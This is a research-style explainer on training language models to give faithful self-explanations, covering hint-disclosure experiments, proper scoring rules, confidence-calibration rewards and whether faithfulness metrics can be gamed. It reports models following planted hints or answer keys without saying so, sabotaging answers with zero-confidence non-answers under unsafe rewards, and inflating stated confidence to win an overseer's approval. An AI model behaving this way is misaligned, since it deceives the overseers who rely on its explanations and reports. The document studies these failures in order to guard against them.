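# Designing rewards for honest self-explanation that cannot be gamed

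## What is a faithful self-explanation, and why reward one?

A self-explanation is a large language model's account of why it gave an answer or how it tends to behave. It may be a few sentences after the answer or a chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. People read self-explanations to decide whether to trust a diagnosis or a piece of code, and developers monitor them for signs of misbehaviour. Both uses depend on the explanation being true of the model, so researchers have begun to score explanations for honesty and use the score as a reward in training. However, a model may learn to raise the score without making its explanations more reliable.

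### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out the distinction that later work relies on. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. Its output will resemble human reasons, but those reasons may have nothing to do with the decision. They warn that when an explanation has legal consequences, one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

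*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation. This suits language models well because much of their training rewards responses that people like. In *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, Šekrst (2026) remarks that it would be unsurprising if models trained on reasons that satisfy human evaluators became good at producing such reasons.

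Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question. Someone then adds a line to the prompt: "A professor thinks the answer is B." The model now answers B and justifies it with a subject-matter argument that never mentions the professor. The argument may be fluent and persuasive, but it leaves out the reason the answer changed.

This happens with real models. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, added almost exactly this line to questions from MMLU, a standard exam in school and university subjects. They sampled three small open models hundreds of times per question, with and without the hint. On average, the hint multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by a roughly constant factor, except where the model was already nearly certain either way. Hints attributed to a professor had the largest effect, but those attributed to a friend or a dog also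 had one. In two of the models, the hint still made the suggested answer more likely even when the prompt included a statement that the source was right 0% of the time.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. A text has explanatory faithfulness if it describes the process that produced the decision, and causal faithfulness if the decision depends on the text. Suppose the model answers B because of the professor's hint and says so afterwards. The explanation is correct, but it came too late to affect the answer. Now suppose the model reads the hint, writes a chain of thought that leads to B, and answers from that chain without mentioning the hint's influence. Editing the chain would change the answer, so the chain is causally faithful, but it doesn't explain why the model reasoned towards B. *CoTs remain monitorable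 when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) reports this pattern at one training stage of the open model OLMo-3. The model reworked its derivation until it reached the planted answer, then presented the result as its own insight.

Researchers test causal faithfulness by altering the model's written reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of test. The first checks whether a model needs its reasoning, by cutting the text short or deleting steps. The second checks whether the reasoning constrains the model, by planting an error and observing what follows. A model can pass either kind and still never mention the professor, so rewards for honest self-explanation aim mainly at explanatory faithfulness.

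Causal dependence does affect how easily a model can hide things, though. Dhoot and colleagues also gave eleven models hints that required a calculation to decode, such as a sum over letter positions. For most of the models, the rate of following such a hint without showing the calculation fell to about chance. The problem remains for hints like the professor's, which a model can act on without writing anything down.

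### Measuring whether models disclose a hint

Let x be the input, y the model's answer and e its explanation. Let z be a factor that an experimenter inserts into the input, here the professor's sentence. Influence, I, is 1 if inserting z changes the answer and 0 otherwise. Mention, M, is 1 if the explanation names z and 0 otherwise. In the example, I = 1 and M = 0.

Influence can also be measured on a scale, using the total variation distance between the model's answer probabilities before and after the insertion. This runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete reversal). In an example from Siegel and colleagues, the model judged whether a passage about a man sweeping the ground implied that he was outdoors. Inserting the word "greyish" before "building" raised the model's probability for "yes, it follows" from 0.2% to 93.8%, an influence of 0.94. The model's explanation mentioned the sweeping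 but not "greyish". Influence has to be measured by experiment because no reader would have guessed from common sense that this word mattered.

The disclosure rate is then P(M = 1 | I = 1), the share of influenced answers whose explanation names the influence. *CRoS* (2026), which tests a training reward for causal reasoning, measures this rate on questions that the model answers correctly without a hint. It inserts hints towards wrong answers, so the hint probably caused any switch in the answer. The rate is the share of these switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

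The most recent figure for a professor's hint comes from *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, November 2026), which found that the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model mentioned the hint in 73% of cases. This figure is rough because it comes from one model and about 30 selected cases. *Lie to Me* (Young, March 2026) is a broader survey, covering 12 open-weight models and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models disclosed the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was 53.9% for sycophancy hints, the category closest to the professor's hint.

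In 2025, Anthropic reported disclosure rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1, averaged over hint types that included a Stanford professor's opinion. Disclosure may have improved since then, but the studies differ in their models, hints and scoring methods. Young reports that three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Concealment also persists in newer models. In experiments by Dhoot and colleagues, GPT-5.5 followed a planted answer key without acknowledging it 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same option by chance.

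These rates describe the reasoning text, which many users never see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares that text with the visible answer in 10,506 cases where a hint influenced the model's answer. Both acknowledged the hint in 32.4% of cases, only the reasoning did in 55.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. The visible answer therefore left out the hint in about two thirds of cases.

An explanation that mentions a cue may still be unfaithful. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, point out that a model can name a cue once in its reasoning and follow it throughout without ever saying that it decided to. At the end of training in the OLMo-3 experiments, 76% of the reasoning texts that did not acknowledge relying on the planted answer still named the planted material somewhere. Li and colleagues likewise do not treat their 73% as a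 measure of faithfulness, because a mention does not establish that the cue had the effect the text describes.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful, because any short narrative must leave out most of a large computation. With a larger budget for generating text, models mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings. M = 0 therefore shouldn't be treated as proof of concealment. But the argument is less convincing as a defence of the explanation, since a hint that changes the answer is one of the last things a short account should leave out.

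### Why train for it

Models' explanations of their own behavior already help predict it, so they are worth improving. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models by giving their explanations to five simulators, which are other models that predict what the explained model will do on a related input. The explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap between the simulators' accuracy without them and perfect accuracy. They also helped more than explanations written by other models, including stronger ones, which suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five simulators to the wrong prediction.

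Ordinary training does not seem to close the rest of the gap. According to Young's summary of the Anthropic experiments, reinforcement learning on outcomes made the reasoning modestly more faithful and then stopped helping. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. A remaining option is to reward the explanation itself.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and score. The model produces an output, a reward function turns the output into a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek used for R1, samples several outputs for the same prompt and scores them against one another. If the rewards are r₁, …, r_G, output i receives the advantage

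Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

The algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. In the standard form, every token in an output shares the same advantage, so if the output contains both an answer and an explanation, a reward meant for the explanation also changes how the model answers.

Any faithfulness score is a proxy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, that the available proxies rest on different assumptions, and that validating them remains an open problem. A proxy can still be adequate for measurement if it tracks faithfulness across the explanations that models happen to write. But when the proxy is used as a reward, training searches for high-scoring explanations,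 including odd ones that no model wrote before, and reinforces them even when they are unfaithful.

A standard result, which Guo and colleagues apply to hint-following, shows how strong the pull can be. Suppose training maximises the reward r minus a penalty of weight β for drifting away from the original model π₀. With no other restriction, the best policy is

π*(y, e | x) ∝ π₀(y, e | x) · exp(r(x, y, e) / β).

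Suppose a trick explanation scores 0.2 more than an honest one, and β is 0.02. The formula multiplies the odds of the trick against the honest explanation by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A trick that was a thousand times rarer than the honest explanation ends up about 22 times as common. Real training runs stop short of this optimum, but they move towards it. If the honest explanation scores 0.2 more instead, the odds shift in its favour by the same factor.

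### Gaming and incentive compatibility

Gaming, or reward hacking, means raising a measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure. A model can game a reward for explanations through the words, the behaviour they describe, or the instrument that scores them.

The words of an explanation are the easiest thing for the model to change. If the model is rewarded for naming the professor, it can list everything in the prompt, whether or not any of it mattered. M is then always 1, so the reader can't learn anything about I from it. The simplest mention rewards have this weakness.

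A model can also change its behaviour instead of its explanations. OLMo-3 illustrates this, although it wasn't being trained for disclosure. Between the end of its supervised fine-tuning and the end of its reinforcement learning, the share of questions on which it followed the planted answer fell from 19% to 10%, while the share of those cases in which it concealed doing so rose from 43% to 51%. Overall, concealed following fell from about 8 questions in 100 to about 5. A reward that penalised concealed cases per question would therefore have risen, even though the model was, if anything, slightly less open about the hints it did use. Following fewer bad hints is welcome, but it doesn't make the explanations more honest. The behaviour can also change for the worse, for example if a model learns to always obey professors, because it can then explain itself truthfully in one line.

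The instrument may be a judge (a model or person that reads the output and assigns the reward), a simulator, or a device that reads the model's internal state. Each makes errors, and a model can learn to exploit them during training. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models a set of security analyses, together with the code and the reference answer. Human reviewers had marked 34 of the analyses incorrect, and the jury marked only 4 of those 34 incorrect. One analysis it accepted described a buffer overflow that could not occur in the way claimed. Such a jury would reward coherent explanations even when they were wrong.

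A reward is incentive-compatible if honest reporting is a best policy for whoever receives the reward. The classic example is the proper scoring rule, which scores forecasts so that a forecaster's expected score is highest when it reports its true belief. For explanations, if h is the honest account of a decision, the expected value of r(x, y, h) must be at least as high as that of r(x, y, e) for every other explanation e. This condition holds the answer y fixed, but a model in training can also change y. A reward may therefore satisfy the condition while the model can still raise its reward by changing its behaviour. The expectation must also include the judge's errors, because the model receives the reward the judge actually gives, even when an ideal judge would give a different one.

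Even a reward that fully meets the condition determines only which policy scores best, not whether training will find it. GRPO learns from differences in reward among the outputs it samples for each prompt. If a model names the professor in 1% of its explanations and GRPO draws eight outputs per prompt, only about one group in thirteen contains an honest explanation. If the other explanations all earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the remaining groups. Similarly, a reward with an exploit can look sound through a short training run because the model has not yet sampled the exploit.

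## When does a scoring rule make honesty the best policy?

Someone who pays for a weather forecast wants the forecaster's real opinion of the chance of rain, and can make the payment depend on both the forecast and the weather that follows. A scoring rule is a formula for that payment. In a language model's self-explanation, the closest counterpart to the forecast is a statement of confidence, such as "I am 70% sure of this answer". This is the easiest self-report to reward for honesty, because it is a single number about the model's own performance and someone can often check the answer.

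Let q be the confidence that the model states and p the probability of being right that it actually believes. Let a be the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A scoring rule charges the model S(q, a), so the model expects to pay

p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0).

The rule is proper if no report has a lower expected penalty than the honest one, q = p, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the same definition in terms of rewards. Only a strictly proper rule gives the model a reason to be honest. A constant penalty, for example, is proper, but it is the same for every report.

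### The Brier and logarithmic rules

The Brier rule charges the squared error, (q − a)². To see that it is strictly proper, expand the expected charge:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p.

Suppose the model assigns a 0.7 probability to its answer being right. If it reports 0.7, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it claims certainty, the penalty is 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, for an expected penalty of 0.30. If the squared error is replaced with the absolute error |q − a|, which looks just as reasonable, the expected penalty for the honest report is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while the expected penalty for claiming certainty is still 0.30. The expected absolute error is linear in q, so a report of 0 or 1 always minimizes it. A model trained on it would learn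 to report 100% whenever it assigned its answer a more than 50% chance of being right.

The logarithmic rule gives a penalty of −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the reported probability of being right. If the actual belief is p, the slope of the expected penalty is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p, where the expected penalty is smallest. With a belief of 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.61 for reporting 0.7, 0.76 for reporting 0.9, and infinite for reporting 1.

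Both rules come from one construction. Switch from charges to rewards, and let G be any strictly convex function, meaning a curve that bends upwards throughout. Pay G(q) + G′(q)(1 − q) for a right answer and G(q) − G′(q)q for a wrong one. A model with belief p then expects

G(q) + G′(q)(p − q).

This is the height, at p, of the line that touches the curve at q. A convex curve never falls below its tangent lines, so the model maximises its expected reward by reporting p, its honest belief. Conversely, every proper rule comes from a convex curve. For a fixed report, the expected reward is a straight line in p. Under a proper rule, the honest report gives the highest of these lines at every p, so the expected reward for honesty follows their upper edge, which is always convex. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterised the proper rules for finite sets of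 outcomes in 1956, Savage made them a foundation for the theory of subjective probability in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery completed the characterisation in 2007.

The curvature of G determines how much a false report lowers the expected score. Misreporting p by a small amount δ lowers it by about ½G″(p)δ². The Brier rule comes from G(p) = p² − p, so the loss is δ² at every p, and exaggerating by ten percentage points lowers the expected score by only 0.01. For the logarithmic rule, the loss is about δ²/(2p(1 − p)), which is 2δ² at p = 0.5 and about 50δ² at p = 0.99.

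### What a scoring rule can ask for

*Eliciting properties of probability distributions* (Lambert, Pennock and Shoham, 2008) studies which features of a distribution a scoring rule can draw out. A feature is elicitable if some rule makes its true value the best report. Squared error elicits the mean, while absolute error elicits the median. This use of the median explains the failure above, because the median of a right-or-wrong outcome is 1 whenever p is more than one half.

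No scoring rule that asks only for the variance can always make the true variance the only best report. Expected scores are averages, so a report that is best under two distributions is also best under any mixture of them. An outcome that is certain to be 0 has zero variance, and so does one that is certain to be 1. Any rule that makes zero the best report in both cases also makes it a best report for a fair coin toss between 0 and 1, whose variance is 0.25. The designer can avoid the problem by asking for the mean and the mean square, then calculating the variance from them.

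The same obstacle affects explanations. Suppose we reward a model for reporting how far the professor's hint moved the probability of answer B, ignoring direction, and we score the report using one run with the hint and one without. Shifts of +0.5 and −0.5 have the same size, but an even mixture of the two has no shift, so no scoring rule can elicit the size directly. A rule can elicit the signed shift or the two probabilities, and the size can be calculated from either.

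### Three conditions

The guarantee depends on three conditions:

- **The outcome is observable.** Whoever pays must learn a, or there is nothing to put into the formula.
- **The report does not move the outcome.** The probability p must stay the same whatever q the model states.
- **The model has no outside stake in the report.** Nothing else in its reward may depend on q.

A model's stated confidence in its answer to a maths problem can meet all three conditions. An answer key exists, the model states its confidence after it has answered, and nothing else in the training reward has to depend on that confidence. Explanations of reasons are harder because usually nobody knows the true reason for a decision, a model can change its behaviour to fit what it says, and people tend to reward explanations they like.

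### Training models to state their confidence

Reinforcement learning on right answers usually pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty:

r = a − (q − a)².

They proved that the expected reward for any given answer is highest when q = p, and that among answers given with honest confidence, it is highest for the one most likely to be right. The second result follows from the identity above, because when q = p the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p.

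To test the reward, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a number between 0 and 1. They trained it with GRPO but left out the division by the group's standard deviation, which would have scaled the penalty differently from one group to the next.

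The main measure was expected calibration error, which is calculated by sorting answers into bins by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. On HotpotQA, the error was 0.37 after training on correctness alone and 0.03 with the Brier penalty, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On maths problems, the penalty reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10. On six datasets unlike the HotpotQA training questions, it reduced the average error from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large.

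A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence would have an error of zero. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how often a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one. On HotpotQA this rose from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.69. The model's confidence had become somewhat informative about individual answers, but it still often failed to separate right ones from wrong ones.

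Most of the gain came from the reward, not the instruction to reflect. When prompted to analyse its uncertainty, the model trained on correctness alone had a calibration error of 0.34, down only slightly from 0.37. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of 0.09 even without writing an analysis.

The reward improved the written analyses less than the stated confidence. On maths problems the analyses remained generic and were often unconnected to particular steps of the solution. The researchers also trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was right. Small classifiers did better when given the analyses, but a seven-billion-parameter classifier did about as well without them. This matters for self-explanation generally because the Brier penalty checks only the stated confidence, not the reasons the model gives for it.

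Training also gets closer to the optimum with some models than with others. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) did supervised fine-tuning with a Brier loss on the probabilities a model gives to each confidence level from 0 to 100. They proved that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the level nearest its true chance of being correct. On HotpotQA, calibration error fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model with eight billion parameters, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B.

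### Why a deliberately wrong answer can pay

A model in training chooses both its answer and its confidence, so it can lower its penalty by giving a bad answer. Under the Brier penalty alone, the expected penalty for honest confidence is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This is 0.21 at p = 0.7 and 0 at p = 0. A model that writes nonsense and reports 0% confidence is therefore perfectly calibrated and receives no penalty.

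When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, it began giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. Its confidence reports were all true, but it had raised its score by changing the behaviour they described.

Adding a reward of 1 for correctness closes this loophole under the Brier rule. An honest model's expected reward is then p², where p is the chance that its answer is right, and this is never below the 0 that a surely wrong answer earns. The same bonus isn't enough under the logarithmic rule. If a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right, the expected bonus is 0.5 and the expected penalty is 0.693, for a total of −0.193. The model would earn more, 0, by giving a surely wrong answer at zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence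 Calibration*, calculated that such sabotage earns more than honesty whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Doubling the Brier penalty also reopens the loophole, because the expected reward becomes p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative below p = 0.5.

Tan and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards are safe. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer at confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Under a proper rule, the honest model's expected reward changes with its chance p of being right at the rate f(p) − g(p). A right answer must therefore never earn less than a wrong answer at the same confidence. If f rises with confidence and g falls, this only needs to be checked near zero confidence. The logarithmic rule fails the check because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero.

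We can picture a safe reward as a set of bets, each with a threshold t. A bet wins 1 if the answer is right and loses t/(1 − t) if it is wrong, and declining it yields nothing. A bet is worth taking exactly when p, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than t. Stating confidence c amounts to accepting every bet with a threshold below c, so reporting confidence honestly means accepting exactly the bets worth taking. A better answer can only make the bets more valuable. Tan and colleagues proved that every safe reward is a weighted sum of such bets, plus fixed payments that are at least as large for right answers as for wrong ones.

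Whether a model learns to exploit the loophole depends on the task. In a toy problem built by Damani and colleagues, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. With the logarithmic penalty, it gave an invalid answer at zero confidence almost every time. With the Brier penalty, it made real predictions and was right 34.4% of the time. But on HotpotQA, the logarithmic penalty lowered accuracy by only a few points, and they saw no sign that the model was giving wrong answers on purpose.

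Tan and colleagues did find sabotage on ordinary question sets. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with different rewards and measured its accuracy by difficulty. The first three columns below show results on HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed at random, and the last shows results on DeepMath, a set of hard maths problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, medium |
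|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 39.4% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 38.0% |
| Correctness and double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

As the theory predicts, the unsafe rewards did proportionally more damage on harder questions, because the model's best answer there is more often below the break-even point. Some responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues warn that such non-answers can be hard to notice, since overall accuracy may rise during training while the model stops answering some questions.

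However, safe incentives did not guarantee good training. One reward that met all the conditions, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic rules, reached only 22.6% on the medium DeepMath problems. The incentives don't explain this result, so the problem presumably lies in the training itself. The choice among safe rewards also affected which mistakes remained. Tan and colleagues designed some to penalize overconfidence less than underconfidence, and others to do the reverse. Honesty is optimal under all of them, but the trained models mostly leaned toward whichever error was penalized less.

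An unsafe reward has two fairly simple repairs. The first is to limit the penalty. Tan and colleagues reduced the weight of the logarithmic term to about 0.19, which makes the reward safe for confidences above roughly 0.5%, and accuracy stayed close to that of training on correctness alone. The second is to stop the penalty from affecting the answer. Damani and colleagues took the model they had already trained for correctness and applied the Brier reward only to the analysis and confidence tokens. Accuracy held at 62.0%, with a calibration error of 0.08. The second repair seems more useful for explanations, where the designer also wants to change the explanation without changing the model's behavior.

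### When the report also wins approval

The condition about outside stakes fails whenever a good report brings the model something besides its score. For example, a coding agent might state its confidence before changing a program, and an overseer might approve the change if that confidence is at least t. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that receives a Brier score with weight w_C and, if the overseer approves, a task reward R with weight w_A.

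Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the agent's true chance of success is 0.7. Claiming 0.8 costs it 0.01 in expected score, as calculated earlier. With equal weights, any task reward above 0.01 makes the exaggeration worthwhile. In general, the agent gains by reporting t instead of p whenever

w_A R > w_C (t − p)².

Replacing the sharp threshold with a gradual one doesn't restore honesty. The expected score from a smooth strictly proper rule peaks at the honest report, so its slope there is zero. If the probability of approval rises with the report at that point, a slightly higher report improves the chance of approval while barely lowering the expected score. Lovén and colleagues proved that adding any smooth, non-constant function of the report to the score destroys strict propriety.

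The trilemma itself concerns three goals. The agent is helpful if it always chooses the action with the highest task reward, calibrated if it reports its true chance of success on every task, and autonomous if the overseer approves everything it does. Lovén and colleagues proved that no agent can fully achieve all three, given these assumptions:

- The agent knows its chance of success on each task, and the overseer does not.
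- On some share of tasks, the most rewarding action has a chance of success below the approval threshold.
- Calibration must hold task by task, not just on average.

Stated this way, the impossibility is nearly true by definition, because an honest report below the threshold does not win approval. Any two of the goals are compatible under a sharp threshold, though combining calibration with autonomy also requires a safer action that clears the threshold on every task. The impossibility also depends on requiring more than average calibration. If average calibration were enough, the agent could achieve all three goals by always reporting its overall success rate, provided that rate cleared the threshold, but the overseer would learn nothing about the task at hand.

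The overseer can partly compensate by raising its approval threshold to allow for exaggeration. Suppose it wants to approve actions with at least a 0.8 chance of success, and w_A R/w_C is 0.01. An agent will then exaggerate by up to 0.1, so a threshold of 0.9 approves exactly the right actions, although every agent with a true chance between 0.8 and 0.9 reports 0.9. The method fails if the stake is too large. Once w_A R/w_C exceeds 0.04, some agents below 0.8 will gain by claiming certainty, and no threshold can screen them out.

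Lovén and colleagues tested the incentive without training a model. They sampled up to 32 answers per task from Qwen2.5-7B, computed a confidence for each from its token probabilities, and kept the answer with the highest payoff. With a large approval bonus, the Brier penalty of the selected answers was 41% higher than with no bonus. On tasks where the model's accuracy was below a threshold of 0.7, 66% of the selected confidences were between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% without selection. This confirms that the payoff favours inflated reports, but doesn't show that training would produce them. When the threshold is sharp, a small exaggeration that doesn't reach it only lowers the score, so a learner that starts out honest and explores little may stay honest.

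One remedy is to have a separate model do the reporting and reward it only for accuracy. Its reward doesn't depend on approval, so the usual guarantee that honesty is the best policy applies. However, the reporter needs the same information about the chance of success as the agent has. That may be difficult for self-explanations, because a separate model could lack the self-knowledge that the experiments by Mayne and colleagues pointed to.

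## Can rewards for naming the factors that mattered be gamed?

A designer can score a model's stated confidence by checking whether its answer was right. Scoring its explanation in the same way requires knowing the true reason for the answer. Researchers usually arrange this by planting a reason, as in the experiments with the professor's hint.

### The counterfactual test

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) introduced this method as the counterfactual test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. They inserted a word or short phrase into a question. If the model's answer changed but its new explanation did not mention the insertion, they counted that explanation as unfaithful. In one example, the model read about a man in a black suit playing with a symphony, and judged whether this implied "a tall person in a suit". It answered "neutral", explaining that not all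 men are tall. When "blue" was inserted before "suit", the answer changed to "contradiction", but the model explained only that a man is not a tall person.

Atanasova and colleagues tested small models that they had trained to answer and explain questions from three datasets. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the questions, and also used insertions proposed by an editor model trained for the task. For 31% to 59% of the questions, depending on the model and dataset, they found an insertion that changed the answer but was missing from the explanation. Because they were searching for failures, this range doesn't measure how often explanations are unfaithful overall. An inserted word may also act indirectly by shifting the model's attention to another part of the input, and an explanation that names that part may be partly right. They assumed that such cases are rare.

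The score from this test is the disclosure rate defined earlier, P(M = 1 | I = 1), where I is influence and M is mention. It excludes cases where the insertion made no difference, so an unnecessary mention doesn't lower the score. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a model can therefore get a perfect score by repeating the whole input as its explanation.

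Something similar can happen without any training on the score. Siegel and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B on ECQA, a set of commonsense multiple-choice questions, and on e-SNLI, which contains sentence pairs like the one about the suit. When the model answered before explaining, it left out the influential word in 24% of cases on ECQA and 29% on e-SNLI, so the ECQA explanations looked more faithful. But the ECQA explanations were wordy, repeated much of the question, and mentioned influential words hardly more often than words that made no difference.

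Researchers still use scores of this kind. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the counterfactual test to evaluate a method for improving explanations. *CRoS* reports that its training raised hint acknowledgement to 34.0%, compared with 20.2% for the best competing method. It counts only cases where the hint changed the answer, so part of that gain could come from a general habit of mentioning hints. *CRoS* doesn't reward acknowledgement directly, so its training doesn't particularly encourage this habit, but a reward based on the disclosure rate would.

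### Scores that require mentions to track influence

The 2024 paper replaced the disclosure rate with the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), which measures how strongly mentions of a factor correlate with the size of the shift it causes in the model's answer probabilities, using total variation distance. Under this test, a model gains nothing by mentioning everything. Using probabilities also avoids an oddity of the original test, which counts a move from 49% to 51% as influential if it changes the top answer, but may ignore a move from 1% to 49%.

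Many commercial models don't reveal their probabilities, so Siegel and colleagues proposed a simpler version in 2025, the phi-CCT. This is the correlation between M and the yes-or-no influence I. Let s be the share of insertions that are influential, h the share of influential insertions that the explanations mention (the hit rate), and f the share of the others that they mention (the false-mention rate). The overall mention rate is m = sh + (1 − s)f. The covariance of M and I is sh − sm, which simplifies to s(1 − s)(h − f). Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

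phi = √(s(1 − s)) · (h − f) / √(m(1 − m)).

Across 75 models and many prompts, phi-CCT explained 92% of the variance in CCT scores, while the original counterfactual test explained only 9%.

They also proposed F-AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common influential insertions are. They asked for explanations of different lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive, and plotted the hit rate against the false-mention rate for each length. F-AUROC is the area under the outer boundary of these points, including the points for never mentioning anything and always mentioning everything. It runs from 0.5 to 1.

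To compare the scores, they defined a form of gameability. A score is α-gameable if some model can reach α, given unlimited data, even though its mentions are statistically independent of influence. Such explanations tell a reader nothing about which insertions mattered. They proved four results:

- **The counterfactual test is 1-gameable on every dataset.** Take a model that answers at random, so that some answers change, and repeats its input as the explanation. It mentions every insertion and scores 1.
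- **CCT is at most 0-gameable.** If mention and influence are independent, their covariance is zero, so the measured correlation approaches zero as the data grow.
- **phi-CCT is at most 0-gameable**, for the same reason.
- **F-AUROC is at most 0.5-gameable.** Independence makes the hit rate equal the false-mention rate at every length. All the points then fall on the diagonal, and the area under the diagonal is 0.5, the lowest possible score.

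These theorems rule out a good score for explanations that carry no information about influence. They don't show that the most truthful explanation scores highest, which is what incentive compatibility requires.

For phi-CCT, the truth scores highest if the model knows exactly which insertions changed its answer, because a correlation of 1 requires M = I in every case. But for CCT, the highest score goes to a model that mentions only insertions whose shift in probability is above some threshold, because a mention is all or nothing while the shift is a matter of degree. The threshold depends on the other insertions in the dataset. If three insertions shift the probabilities by 0, 0.3 and 1, the score is highest when the explanations mention only the last one. If the shifts are 0, 0.3 and 0.3, it is highest when they mention both insertions that had an effect.

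A model with imperfect self-knowledge also has to decide how much suspicion justifies a mention.

### Rewarding agreement case by case

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each explanation, but a correlation exists only across a set of them. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, therefore rewarded agreement in each case:

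r = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise.

If the model thinks there is a probability p that an insertion changed its answer, it earns p on average for mentioning the insertion and 1 − p for leaving it out, so it does best by mentioning it when p is above one half. The reward therefore elicits the model's best yes-or-no guess, but not how sure the model is or how far the insertion moved its probabilities. The absolute-error rule from the previous section has the same weakness, because r equals 1 − |M − I|.

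When few insertions matter, the best guess is nearly always no. Suppose 100 of 1,000 insertions changed the model's answer, and the model has some idea which ones:

- It strongly suspects 48 insertions, of which 30 were influential.
- It weakly suspects 147, of which 30 were influential.
- It does not suspect the remaining 805, of which 40 were influential.

If the model mentions every insertion it suspects was influential, it names 60 of the 100 influential insertions and 135 of the 900 others, a hit rate of 60% and a false-mention rate of 15%. Its explanations agree with the facts in 60 + 765 = 825 cases, for an average reward of 0.825. Its explanations are informative, with a phi of about 0.34. A model that never mentions anything agrees in 900 cases and earns a higher reward, 0.90, even though its explanations are useless.

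The table compares four policies on these data and on balanced data, where half of the insertions are influential. Each policy has the same hit and false-mention rates on both. Phi is undefined when mentions never vary, but the table lists it as zero, as Cheah and colleagues do.

| Policy | Disclosure rate | Agreement, 10% influential | Phi, 10% influential | Agreement, balanced | Phi, balanced |
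|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention nothing | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Mention everything | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Mention all suspicions | 0.60 | 0.825 | 0.34 | 0.725 | 0.46 |
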